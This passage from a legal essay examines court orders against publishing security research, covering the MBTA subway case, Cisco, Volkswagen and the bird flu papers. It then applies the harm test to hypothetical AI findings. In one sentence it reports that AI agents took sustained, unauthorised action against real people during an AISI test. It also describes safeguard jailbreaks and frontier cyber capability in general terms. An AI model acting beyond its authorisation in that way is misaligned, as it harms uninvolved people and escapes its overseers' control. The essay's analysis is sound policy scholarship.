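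On August 4 the students and Rivest met a transit police sergeant and an FBI agent. The students promised to leave out the details that others would need to exploit the flaws, and to write a confidential report for the MBTA. *Reply to Opposition to Motion for Reconsideration of Temporary Restraining Order* (Anderson, Ryan and Chiesa, 2008) quotes the sergeant's later sworn statement that he and the agent were "both comfortable and confident" that the students would keep this promise. The MBTA's managers still wanted to see the slides, but had not received them by Friday, August 8, when the agency sued.

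The MBTA relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. The act forbids knowingly causing the "transmission" of a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorisation. A victim can ask for an injunction if the violation causes certain kinds of harm, such as a loss of at least $5,000. The MBTA's *Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* also asked the court to forbid the students to say publicly that anyone had compromised the fare system.

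### The Saturday hearing

Judge Douglas Woodlock, who was covering emergencies that weekend, heard the case on Saturday. The students' lawyers had sent the slides to the MBTA at 4:38 that morning, so the agency had no sworn expert evidence about them. Its lawyer, Ieuan Mahony, took the judge through the slides himself.

According to the U.S. District Court's *MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on Aug. 9, 2008* (2008), Woodlock decided that the talk itself would be a "transmission". Jennifer Granick of EFF, arguing for the students, replied that the act covers sending something harmful to a computer, not describing a flaw to an audience. She added that the MBTA had not lost any money. Woodlock answered that an injunction is meant to prevent a loss, so he did not have to wait for one.

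Granick also argued that most of the material was already public, and that the students would withhold the one new detail an attacker needed. Woodlock, who described her position as "nothing new except what's new and what's new isn't new", asked why they had to give the talk if everybody knew its contents. He thought anything new they added would help attackers decide where to look.

This reasoning would count against any talk, since it treats old information as pointless and new information as dangerous. It overlooks that a talk can tell the public something new without helping a thief. The students could have shown that they had defeated the MBTA's protection without explaining how, and passengers would have learned that the system was weak. Woodlock had better grounds for concern about the software tools, which the MBTA had not seen.

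The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Temporary Restraining Order* (2008) barred the students for ten days from providing any program, information, code or command that would help someone "in any material way" to get around the fare system's security. The judge refused to stop them from saying that the system was insecure, because that was "open to fair comment" and the MBTA's embarrassment did not count as damage.

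Woodlock applied the ordinary four-factor test. He considered the harm to the students "minimal" and thought the MBTA might lose substantial revenue. He said that the First Amendment required a balance, but did not mention the heavy presumption against prior restraints. Under Stewart's harm test, the MBTA would have had almost no case, because lost fares are a financial harm, depend on passengers choosing to cheat, and fall far short of damage to the nation or its people.

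Granick objected that the students could not tell which statements the order covered. Woodlock had said he worried about what "smart people" might do with the information, and a speaker cannot know what a smart listener will work out. The students cancelled the talk on EFF's advice, according to The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper. They had little choice, because the federal appeals court for Massachusetts, which had excused the Providence newspaper, expected publishers to try an emergency appeal before defying an order, and Woodlock's order took effect at 1:30 p.m. on Saturday, the day before the talk.

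### Why the order ended

The case then went to Judge George O'Toole. On August 14 he left the order in place and told the students to give the MBTA their class paper and the software they had meant to release. The students objected that a government agency was using a lawsuit to review academic work before publication, much as a licenser would.

On August 18 the MBTA asked for a five-month preliminary injunction, saying it needed that time to repair the CharlieTicket system. Its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion to Convert Temporary Restraining Order* (2008) also argued that the talk was incitement under *Brandenburg*, because the students had advertised free rides to an audience that included criminal hackers. It added that MBTA records linked illegally altered tickets to the presentation. The slogan about free rides made the incitement argument look stronger than it was. The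 argument was weak because one slide warned that the attacks were "very illegal" and the students had promised to leave out details that a listener would need to carry them out.

O'Toole refused the injunction on August 19 and dissolved the restraining order, which was due to expire that day. The Digital Media Law Project reports that he read "transmission" as a technical term that probably did not cover a discussion of security. He also found that the MBTA's future loss was only "a matter of possibility". He noted the public interest in such discussions but said his conclusion about the statute did not rely on the First Amendment.

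The ruling is therefore of limited use to other researchers. It suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not cover giving a talk, but it doesn't establish what a plaintiff would have to prove under a statute that fits the case better. The students also won nine days after they were due to speak at the conference. The MBTA dropped its claims against them in October, and by December they were helping it improve the system.

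### Cisco and Michael Lynn

An earlier dispute ended before any judge could examine the free speech question. In July 2005, Michael Lynn was working for the network protection firm Internet Security Systems (ISS) and had found a way to take control of Cisco routers, which direct traffic across the internet. According to The Register (2005), he resigned to present the work at the Black Hat security conference.

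Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and the conference the same day for copyright infringement and misuse of trade secrets, according to eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005). In *More Tales From 'Ciscogate'*, Granick (2005) recalls settling the case for Lynn within 24 hours. Lynn accepted a permanent injunction that barred him from repeating the presentation or using Cisco code in his possession for further security research.

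Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) says that the company sued because Lynn published a flaw outside the industry's usual procedures, not because he had identified it. Cisco also said that it and ISS had prepared a substitute talk that described the flaw without revealing code. Lynn thought that waiting a year would give somebody time to write a worm, a program that spreads by itself from router to router. Cisco had already issued a fix in April, according to Computer Weekly's *Cisco, Black Hat litigation comes to a close*, but it protected only the customers who installed it.

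Lynn agreed to his injunction, as one agrees to a secrecy contract, so it has little value as precedent. But in return he got only the end of a lawsuit by two companies. A researcher with no employer and a large legal bill may accept an order that a court would not have imposed after a full hearing.

### The Volkswagen injunction

The English High Court issued an order against academics in *Volkswagen v. Garcia* (2013). Flavio Garcia, of the University of Birmingham, and two Dutch colleagues, Roel Verdult and Baris Ege, had found a serious weakness in Megamos Crypto, a secret algorithm in the immobilisers that prevent millions of cars from starting without the right key. The researchers told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012 and planned to publish in August 2013. Volkswagen learned of the paper only in May 2013 and sued.

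The researchers had worked out the algorithm from software that another company sold to people who make replacement car keys. Mr Justice Birss thought that this company had probably misused a trade secret and that the researchers should have realised it. He accepted that somebody could have obtained the algorithm lawfully by analysing the chip for about €50,000. On June 25 he forbade them to publish the paper with the algorithm until a full trial. "I recognize the high value of academic free speech," he wrote (quoted in Communications of the ACM, 2013), but he gave more weight to the security of the cars. Verdult spoke at the conference without discussing the flaw. After long negotiations, the paper appeared in 2015 with one sentence removed.

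England protects free expression, though it has no First Amendment. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* discusses the two provisions that Birss had to apply. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows necessary and proportionate limits. Section 12(3) of the Human Rights Act bars judges from stopping a publication before trial unless the claimant is likely to win. Neither provision creates as strong a presumption against prior restraint as American law does, so Birss could weigh the paper against the risk of theft. An American judge who applied the harm test would have had to refuse the injunction, because insurers can pay for stolen cars.

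The lack of a First Amendment does not fully explain the result. In July 2008 a Dutch court, also bound by Article 10, refused to stop a paper on the Mifare Classic, the chip in Boston's CharlieCard. The chip's maker, NXP, had sued researchers at Radboud University Nijmegen. The researchers reported that the judge stressed the importance of publishing scientific results in a democratic society (Radboud University Nijmegen, 2008). One press report collected in *NXP Lawsuit* (2008) quotes the judge as requiring an "urgent and obvious threat to society". The Dutch judge also found that the researchers had dealt carefully with NXP, whereas Birss criticised Garcia and his colleagues for refusing to wait and thought they had relied on a stolen secret.

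### What an order can still protect

The *Nebraska Press* question of whether an order would work was particularly awkward for the MBTA. By the MBTA's own account, the students had put their slides online on June 30, apparently without a password, and the organisers had copied them onto conference CDs before the end of July. The MBTA then attached the slides and the students' confidential report to its public court papers. *The Tech* reported that these documents revealed enough for a reader to repeat the attack on CharlieTickets. The MBTA insisted that the students still held "key information", including software, but it had already published more than they had planned to say on stage.

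In August 2024, the city of Columbus, Ohio, went to court against David Ross, a security researcher, after criminals stole city files and posted them on the dark web, a part of the internet that people need special software to reach. Ross had shown reporters that the files contained residents' personal details, which contradicted the mayor's assurances. The city argued that although the files were public, few people could have found them without his help, and a county judge granted a temporary restraining order against spreading them. Because the order protected private records rather than details of a security flaw, a judge could more easily separate Ross's statements about the city from the data he was not allowed to share.

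It also matters who else has the method. Marcia Hofmann, another of the students' lawyers, argued in a statement from EFF that silencing researchers does not improve security, because the flaw existed before they found it. But publication can increase the number of people able to use the flaw. Mahony made a better argument at the hearing, that the slides would save an attacker the time needed to work out the method alone. A judge can ask experts how much time that is. For the immobiliser, the time saved depended on whether car thieves could already buy the key-making software, which cost about €1,000.

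A lawsuit can draw attackers' attention to a flaw. Schneier (2005) wrote in *More Lynn/Cisco Information* that the attempt to muzzle Lynn made the flaw the biggest story of the conference and gave hackers a motive to exploit it. A report reposted by LinuxSecurity describes half a dozen researchers in a room working on two Cisco routers in response to the legal action. A plaintiff can reduce this problem by filing technical documents under seal, as the MBTA should have done, but the suit would still reveal that the flaw was real.

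### Coordinated disclosure

Under coordinated disclosure, which the courts in these cases called "responsible disclosure", a researcher tells the manufacturer about a flaw privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Communications of the ACM gives the usual period as six weeks for software and six months for hardware. Coordinated disclosure is milder than an injunction, so a judge who follows *Nebraska Press* should ask whether it would be enough.

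The researcher normally sets the publication date at the start. Without a date, a manufacturer can postpone an expensive repair for as long as outsiders don't know about the flaw. Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson, a lawyer and a cryptographer who criticised the Volkswagen ruling, thought that Birss had missed this. Birss treated the practice as advance warning and considered it irresponsible to publish when the manufacturer wanted more time. Garcia and his colleagues had given the chip's maker nine months. Their warning did not reach Volkswagen for the first six, and although this caused the company real difficulty, the researchers were not responsible for the delay.

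Woodlock had a stronger complaint in Boston, because the MBTA met the students only six days before the talk. He relied on industry standards that call for giving a system's owner reasonable time to repair it. Anderson and colleagues answered that these standards have no legal force, and that the MBTA's version would let an agency with poor security decide when, or whether, the public learned of it. They were right about the law. A judge may treat a researcher's failure to give notice as evidence of greater danger, since nobody has had time to make repairs, but that failure is not itself a ground for a prior restraint.

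A court can also help get security flaws fixed without blocking publication. The MBTA asked for an order requiring the students to hand over enough information to reproduce and fix the flaws. Such an order raises a separate First Amendment problem because it compels speech, but it leaves the researchers free to publish.

### Orders with an end date

The orders and requests in these cases differed greatly in length.

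| Order or request | When it would end | Who controlled the end |
|---|---|---|
| The MBTA's first request | When its suppliers had had "sufficient time" for repairs | Mostly the MBTA and its suppliers |
| Woodlock's order | After ten days | The judge |
| The MBTA's second request | After five months | The judge, using the MBTA's estimate |
| The Volkswagen injunction | At trial or by agreement | The court and both sides |
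| Lynn's injunction | Never | Nobody, unless a court lifted it |

A fixed period is easier to defend than an open-ended ban. It gives the owner a reason to hurry, and if the repair works, publication afterwards does little harm. The judge can also compare the period with the work the repair requires. Under the MBTA's first request, by contrast, a slow supplier would have kept the students silent for longer.

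The students' main objection, which *Carroll* and *Nebraska Press* support, was that even a temporary order is a prior restraint. The delay also harmed them more than its length suggests. They lost the chance to present at the conference, and while they were under the order they could not safely prove the MBTA wrong in public. On August 12, its general manager told the *Boston Globe* that earlier claims about the cards had come to nothing and said, "I'm confident it will be the same thing here." Six days later, the MBTA admitted in court that the CharlieTicket was vulnerable.

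The MBTA replied that the order did not harm the students, because they had always promised to withhold the key details. The students answered that a court has no reason to forbid something nobody intends to do. The students' argument is better, especially because the order was too vague to cover only those details.

A more general reply is that technical information, unlike news, keeps its value during a delay. This reply is weaker when the information would warn customers, who could stop using a faulty product in the meantime. A judge could partly address the objection by letting the author announce the flaw and its seriousness at once, and restraining only the details an attacker needs.

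A time limit reduces how much speech an order suppresses, but it does not make the harm from publication more certain or more serious. A plaintiff who cannot meet the constitutional standard for a permanent ban therefore cannot meet it for a five-month ban either. The limit is also only as reliable as the five-month estimate, which the MBTA and its suppliers had produced themselves. If the repairs had run late, the agency would have had the same reasons to ask for more time.

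## AI findings tested against the standard

The researchers in the Boston and Volkswagen cases had found ways to steal subway rides and cars. AI research can produce findings that might help someone poison a city's water or start an epidemic. A larger harm makes a judge more willing to consider blocking publication, but the government must still prove that publication would cause that harm.

The table applies the harm test to seven findings, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest for a publisher to defend. In each case, an American author has reached the result independently, has signed no secrecy agreement and has not yet published. The Justice Department learns of the plan to publish in time to sue.

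| Finding | Is it speech? | Authority to sue | Is the harm sure and direct? | How soon? | Can anyone repair it? | Who else has it? | Narrower order | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report that a model can break into a hardened network | Yes | No statute | No, because it supplies no method | No particular time | Yes, with better defences | The developer and other testers | Delete any reusable technique | Publisher wins |
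| General weakness in AI safeguards | Yes | No statute | No, because readers must build the attack | Days to months | Usually, if the company runs the model | Many researchers | Withhold working examples | Publisher wins |
| Training method that makes models much stronger | Paper yes, code probably | No statute | No, because several later decisions intervene | Months to years | Nobody can recall the method | Possibly rival laboratories | Withhold code and settings | Publisher wins |
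| Working exploit for an unrepaired flaw in infrastructure | Source code probably, compiled program doubtful | No clear statute | Yes, if a known attacker lacks only this | Hours | Yes, perhaps after weeks | Possibly attackers | Ban the program, allow the warning | Short order possible |
| Practical break of common encryption | Yes | Secrecy law for codes, doubtful | Exposure is nearly sure | At once for recorded messages | Only for future messages | Possibly foreign agencies | Withhold the method, allow a demonstration | Close |
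| Protocol that lets non-experts make a dangerous pathogen | Yes, though perhaps less protected | Biological weapons law, if the author knowingly helps | Depends on how many people would try | Months | Slowly, and not for the dead | Few people, if it is new | Remove key steps | Close |
| Weights of a model that can do several of these | Unsettled | No clear statute | Depends on the model and its users | Days | Nobody can recall the weights | Perhaps others within months | Delay, or a filtered version | Government wins more easily if weights are not speech |

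The last column is for a judge who applies Stewart's formula. A judge who used only the ordinary four factors, as Woodlock did in Boston, would probably grant more of these orders, at least for a few days.

### Reporting what a model can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported on December 1, 2026, that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that the network had stronger security than one AISI had used in April, and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost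 $168.

If an American laboratory wanted to publish a similar report, the government would have almost no case for blocking it. Readers would learn what a model can do, but they wouldn't get the model or a method. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that public users face, so a criminal who read the report could not simply repeat the test. If a technical appendix described a reusable technique, a judge could consider that passage separately.

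To win, the government would have to prove that a particular attacker had one of these models without its safeguards, didn't know what it could do, and would use it once they found out. That is far-fetched, especially since OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability at launch. The publisher's best answer is that defenders need the warning. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by urging organisations to reassess their risks.

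The report's caveats would help the publisher too. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the network had no human defenders and lacked the cloud services most organisations use, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. In court that would be the most important omission, because the government has to prove what people would do with the publication.

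### Safeguards and training methods

A general account of why AI safeguards fail is nearly as easy to defend. If a researcher shows that a common type of filter misses a class of dangerous requests and explains why, but prints no request that works, the government would have to prove three things to block publication. It would have to show that readers could quickly turn the explanation into a working jailbreak, that the jailbreak would give them dangerous help they could not get elsewhere, and that the company could not fix the filter first. A company that runs the model on its own servers can often change a filter within days.

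The general problem is also well known. AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 and found all of them vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique for generating jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. American officials would struggle to call a less specific paper intolerable after an allied government had announced an actual attack. The researcher could add that hospitals and banks buy these systems partly because of their safeguards and ought to know when those safeguards don't work.

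A new training method would worry the government more but would be no easier to suppress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning some AI research because better methods can make models more capable even if governments freeze the amount of computing used to train them. That is a serious argument for regulating a field, but it would help the government little in a suit over one paper. Before the paper could cause harm, a laboratory would have to adopt the method, pay for a training run, produce a dangerous model, and then misuse it or lose control of it.

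Nobody can predict well how a published finding will affect later AI models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a scheme in which high-risk researchers would submit results to officials before publication, but it concedes that the field lacks a strong basis for predicting how a given input to AI development will affect what later models can do. An expert who agreed could not honestly swear that publication would surely cause damage.

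The government's best evidence would come from training two models, one with the method and one without, and showing that only the first had a specific dangerous ability. The government would still need to identify someone who could afford to train such a model and would misuse it. The author would reply that the method makes models better at almost everything, including finding and repairing flaws.

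The harm test works poorly when the danger comes from several papers together. If a dozen papers would together lead to AI systems that nobody can control, a court would let all twelve be published, because no single one would surely cause the disaster. A government that expected such a disaster would do better to regulate training runs, which are expensive and much less like speech.

### Mark and Scher's demand for hard evidence

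Mark and Scher expect a restraint on AI research to survive the harm test only in cases "bolstered by hard evidence". They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, where the government had direct evidence of what a bomb could destroy. In September 2025 they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, and they found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. Their conclusion is more convincing because it runs against their own support for classifying dangerous AI research.

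Measurements in 2026 have weakened part of their factual claim. OpenAI defines a "Critical" model as one that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. AISI said its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach that level. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest class, "Elite".

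AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations in an accident during an AISI exercise. The exercise compared two test networks, using seven models and 122 runs.

These tests are strong evidence that AI models can be dangerous, but not that a publication would be, because nobody in them read a paper and then did something they could not have done before. Mark and Scher's comparison with nuclear weapons has the same gap. The dispute in 1979 was about whether Morland's article would help a country get a hydrogen bomb, not whether the bomb could destroy cities. A court needs to know who would use a finding, what they lack now, and how much of it the finding would supply.

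The 2026 tests don't answer those questions, but similar tests could answer some of them. A laboratory could give a disputed paper to one group of testers or AI agents, withhold it from another, and compare how well they do. If both groups succeeded equally often, the case for an injunction would fail. A large difference would show how much the paper helps, but not that a real attacker was ready to use it.

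Writers who would allow more restraint tend to argue that the harm test does not apply, rather than that AI findings meet it. Trevino and Nikolich treat the release of model weights as conduct. Volokh would make an exception for speech that could cause extraordinary harm. Mark and Scher defend licensing of AI models by citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, where the Supreme Court applied a lower standard and did not require proof that either terrorist group was planning an imminent attack. They think judges may find loss of control over AI too abstract, but would accept a comparison between *Holder* and the spread of biological weapons with AI's help.

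Even that comparison is imperfect, because the Court in *Holder* stressed that people could still speak independently of the designated groups, and an author who posts a paper for everyone is speaking independently.

### An exploit for an unrepaired flaw

A working exploit could satisfy much more of the test. Suppose a researcher has written a program that takes control of the pumps at several hundred water plants, and no fix exists. An expert can run it on a copy of the system to show the judge whether it works, but the judge still has to decide whether anyone would use it.

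The government's best evidence would be records showing that a known group had already entered the plants' office computers and was still trying to reach the pumps. Like the submarine captain who lacks only the sailing date, that group would lack only the finding. The government would also need to show how many plants were exposed, what would happen to the drinking water, and how fast staff could disconnect the pumps from outside networks, because the order should last no longer than that work takes.

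The government's authority to sue would be uncertain. *Debs* helps a little, because the government could compare the water supply to the railways and the mail. A plant's owner might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but on Judge O'Toole's reading that law probably doesn't cover telling people about a flaw. Posting a program for anyone to download goes further, and whether the law covers that is disputed.

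If an AI model can find the same flaw for a few hundred dollars, publishing the researcher's program adds less danger, because attackers will soon have their own. But better models also make the warning more dangerous if they can write the program from it. The government could test this by giving the warning to a capable model and timing how long it takes to write the program. If the model needed ten minutes, the judge would have to choose between suppressing the warning too and refusing the order. Refusal would usually be right, because plant operators cannot protect against a flaw they don't know about.

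The publisher's best answer is that attackers are already using the flaw and the owners have ignored private warnings. The publisher could also argue that engineers need the program to check their own plants, but a judge could address that need by letting the researcher send the program directly to the engineers.

Even under Stewart's formula, a court could probably justify blocking publication of the program alone for a week or two if the government had good evidence that an attacker was waiting to use it. Otherwise, the government could show that the tool was dangerous but not who would use it, so it could not prove that publication would "surely" cause the harm.

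### A practical break of encryption

Among ordinary scientific papers, the government may have its best case for stopping one that describes a practical break of a common cipher. A break is practical if attackers can afford the computing power it takes. The weaknesses that American companies reported in December 2026 apparently did not allow a practical break, since Anthropic and OpenAI described them as no immediate threat to the public.

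Spies can record encrypted messages today and keep them until somebody finds a way to read them. Once a practical method appears, anyone with such recordings and enough computing power can start decrypting them the same day. If "surely" requires only certain exposure to a serious danger, this harm is about as sure as any that a publication can cause. It is also irreparable in the strict sense, because new encryption protects only future messages.

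Repairs would also be slow. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their own systems to newer encryption standards, but they don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027, though critical systems should be done earlier. A hospital with fifteen-year-old equipment would take longer. The harm would therefore be immediate in both senses, because it would come soon and before most users could protect themselves.

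The government would find it harder to prove damage to the nation or its people. Criminals who read bank messages can steal money, which the banks can mostly replace. Officials would need to show that the cipher protects something more serious, such as messages that identify informants or commands that control a power grid. They would also need a demonstration for an independent expert and a list of critical systems that still relied on the cipher.

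The government would then have to show that the likely attackers did not already have the method, which is close to impossible. The companies acknowledge in their own statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. If a foreign agency has been reading the traffic for a year, publishing the paper mostly helps the agency's victims. The government would also have to present a consistent account of the danger. The Rupture Brief notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the NSA's notice of December 2 with the milder joint statement of the same day. An author's lawyer would show the judge both documents.

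A narrower order is unusually practical here because a cryptographer can prove that a cipher is broken, without revealing how, by decrypting messages that other people choose. A judge could let her name the cipher and give this demonstration but forbid her to publish the method for a fixed period. This would give users a believable warning while revealing much less to attackers than publishing the method would.

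Her best reply is that secrecy stops anyone from checking the replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect the government's newer standards, which rest on different mathematics, but outside cryptographers cannot test that claim without seeing the method. If the claim is wrong, the world will spend billions of dollars moving from one broken cipher to another. This is a powerful argument against an order lasting years, but a weaker one against an order lasting three months, during which a few independent cryptographers could study the method in confidence.

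The government would still need authority to sue, and its argument under the secrecy law for codes depends on classifying a private discovery. If it established that authority, an order blocking publication of the method alone for a few months might pass the harm test, but an order against announcing the break should not.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 American officials faced a similar choice over biology research. Instead of suing, they asked scientists to withhold details. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the teams made versions that spread through the air between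 ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu passes between people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The government asked a panel of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to review them. The board had no legal power over publication. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it voted unanimously in December 2011 to ask the journals to leave out the information needed to repeat the experiments, because it thought the benefits did not justify the risk. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed and relayed the request.

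The board asked whether the knowledge "could" let somebody build a virus that would cause a pandemic deadlier than the Spanish flu of 1918. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes the wording and calls the request unprecedented. That question is sensible for an advisory panel, but the harm test requires far more than a possibility of harm. Even with the board's unanimous support, the government would have had trouble obtaining an injunction, and an American court would have had little control over a scientist in Rotterdam.

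In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization's headquarters led to a letter from 22 scientists and health officials calling for full publication. Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, adding information about how the viruses spread. At the end of March the board reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's.

The new information made the viruses look less dangerous, but the board also faced a practical problem. Board member Ken Berns told *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to pass the missing details to people who needed them, "and no agency was willing to take it on". *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June. The Dutch government did use its legal powers, requiring Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, and he applied under protest.

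Kraemer and Gostin argued at the time, in *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, that the American request was lawful, but that forcing the journals to comply would usually have been an unconstitutional prior restraint unless the state had a compelling interest. American public money had paid for both studies, but Kraemer and Gostin thought that even a grant condition requiring review of unclassified research before publication was arguably unconstitutional. MTLR's *Biotechnology, Bioterrorism & the First Amendment* (2012) relies on *Stanford University v. Sullivan*, a 1991 trial court ruling that the government could not make researchers get approval before publishing results it had funded. Officials have more freedom to control the laboratory work. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2012) discusses limiting such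 experiments to the safest and most secure laboratories.

The episode is evidence of how unstable expert forecasts can be. An injunction issued in December 2011 would have rested on a unanimous expert opinion that the same experts abandoned less than four months later. The board used the delay to get better information, and a defender of restraint could argue that this shows the delay worked. But officials got that benefit without a court order, because the scientists and journals had agreed to wait.

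### A pathogen protocol for non-experts

The bird flu experiments required trained virologists and a specialised laboratory. A protocol that let people without that training make a dangerous pathogen would remove the main obstacle that protected the public in 2012. Such a protocol is also the clearest candidate for Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm.

The government could cite the federal biological weapons law, which lets it seek an injunction against conduct the law forbids, including knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation to make a biological weapon. That covers somebody who sends instructions to a terrorist group, but a scientist who publishes for vaccine researchers does not knowingly help any such group. The government would probably have to rely on inherent authority instead, where its claim would be strongest because the danger to life is so great.

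AI models' test scores would not be enough evidence. MLex reports AISI's finding that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology. But answering questions better than an expert is different from guiding a beginner through laboratory work, where experiments fail for reasons textbooks don't mention. A better test would give untrained volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty, with the protocol for some and only public sources for the others. If most of the volunteers with the protocol succeeded and nearly all of the others failed, the government would have the kind of hard evidence that Mark and Scher describe.

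The government would still have to show that somebody would use the protocol to kill people. The number of possible attackers matters more here than in the hydrogen bomb case, where only a few governments could have used Morland's article. If each of N people who want to cause an epidemic has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.5%, that chance is about 5% with ten such people and more than 99% with a thousand.

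This is the government's best way to show that harm would "surely" result, but its weak point is that it assumes the attempts are independent. A hidden mistake in the protocol could make all thousand fail. Nobody has a reliable count of the people who would work for months to start an epidemic, either. A judge should ask how officials arrived at N and p before accepting the result.

"Immediate" is just as hard to apply. An attacker might need months, during which companies that make DNA could tighten their checks on customers and governments could prepare vaccines. On the stricter reading, the government would lose because of that delay. If the countermeasures would take years, the judge would face the same difficulty as in the pacemaker example. Few judges would allow the protocol to be published just because the first deaths were six months away, and they would probably interpret "immediate"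 loosely to prevent it.

The publisher's best answer would resemble the argument that prevailed in 2012, that other scientists need the details to recognise a dangerous strain and design vaccines against it. That argument supports giving the details to those scientists, but not giving everyone else step-by-step instructions written for beginners, so the case for removing key steps is stronger than it was for the bird flu papers. But somebody would have to run the distribution system that no agency wanted to run in 2012. Redaction may also protect less than it would have then. AISI has tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information, and if agents become good at filling in missing laboratory steps, a judge will have to consider what readers could still work out from the redacted version.

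If the trial with volunteers showed a large effect and no comparable protocol was already public, a narrow order barring publication of the key steps would probably be right. To issue it, a court would have to read "immediate" more loosely than the reading that best protects publishers in other cases.

### The weights of a dangerous model

A company that releases the weights of such a model gives users the ability itself, so they don't need the expertise to follow a paper. AISI ran its Zero Energy test without safeguards, which makes the results a poor guide to what the public can do with a model that OpenAI runs on its own servers, but a better guide to what people can do with a model they can download. The Decoder explains that protections such as monitoring and limits on users depend on controlling access to the model, so they cannot reliably carry over once anyone can download it.

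If a court treated the release as conduct, the government would need only a legal right to sue and, under *Winter*, a showing that irreparable harm was likely. The Commerce Department could also try a licensing letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026. If the court treated the weights as speech, the government would have to prove that the release would surely cause direct and immediate damage. Besides testing the exact weights, it would need to know who had enough computing power to run them, which attacks those people wanted to carry out, and whether existing models already let them do so.

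The publisher's best answer is that similar models will be available soon whatever the court does. In 2026 AISI found that the best models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, had four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether downloadable models would match the more recent jumps in ability. The publisher could add that small organisations and independent researchers need strong models for defence and cannot always get access to closed ones.

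That gap gives a judge some idea of how long an order could be useful. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use the time to find and repair flaws before everyone gets the same abilities. The government would have to show that defenders were doing this, with a list of repairs and dates like the one a court would want for an unrepaired exploit.

A narrower order is difficult because nobody can delete a few dangerous passages from a set of weights. A company might instead release a version trained without certain material. AISI tested this on downloadable protein models and found that filtering the training data was effective but might not withstand further training. A judge could also give approved researchers access during the delay. If the order lasted well after comparable models became available, it would mainly silence the American publisher while everyone else used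 those models.
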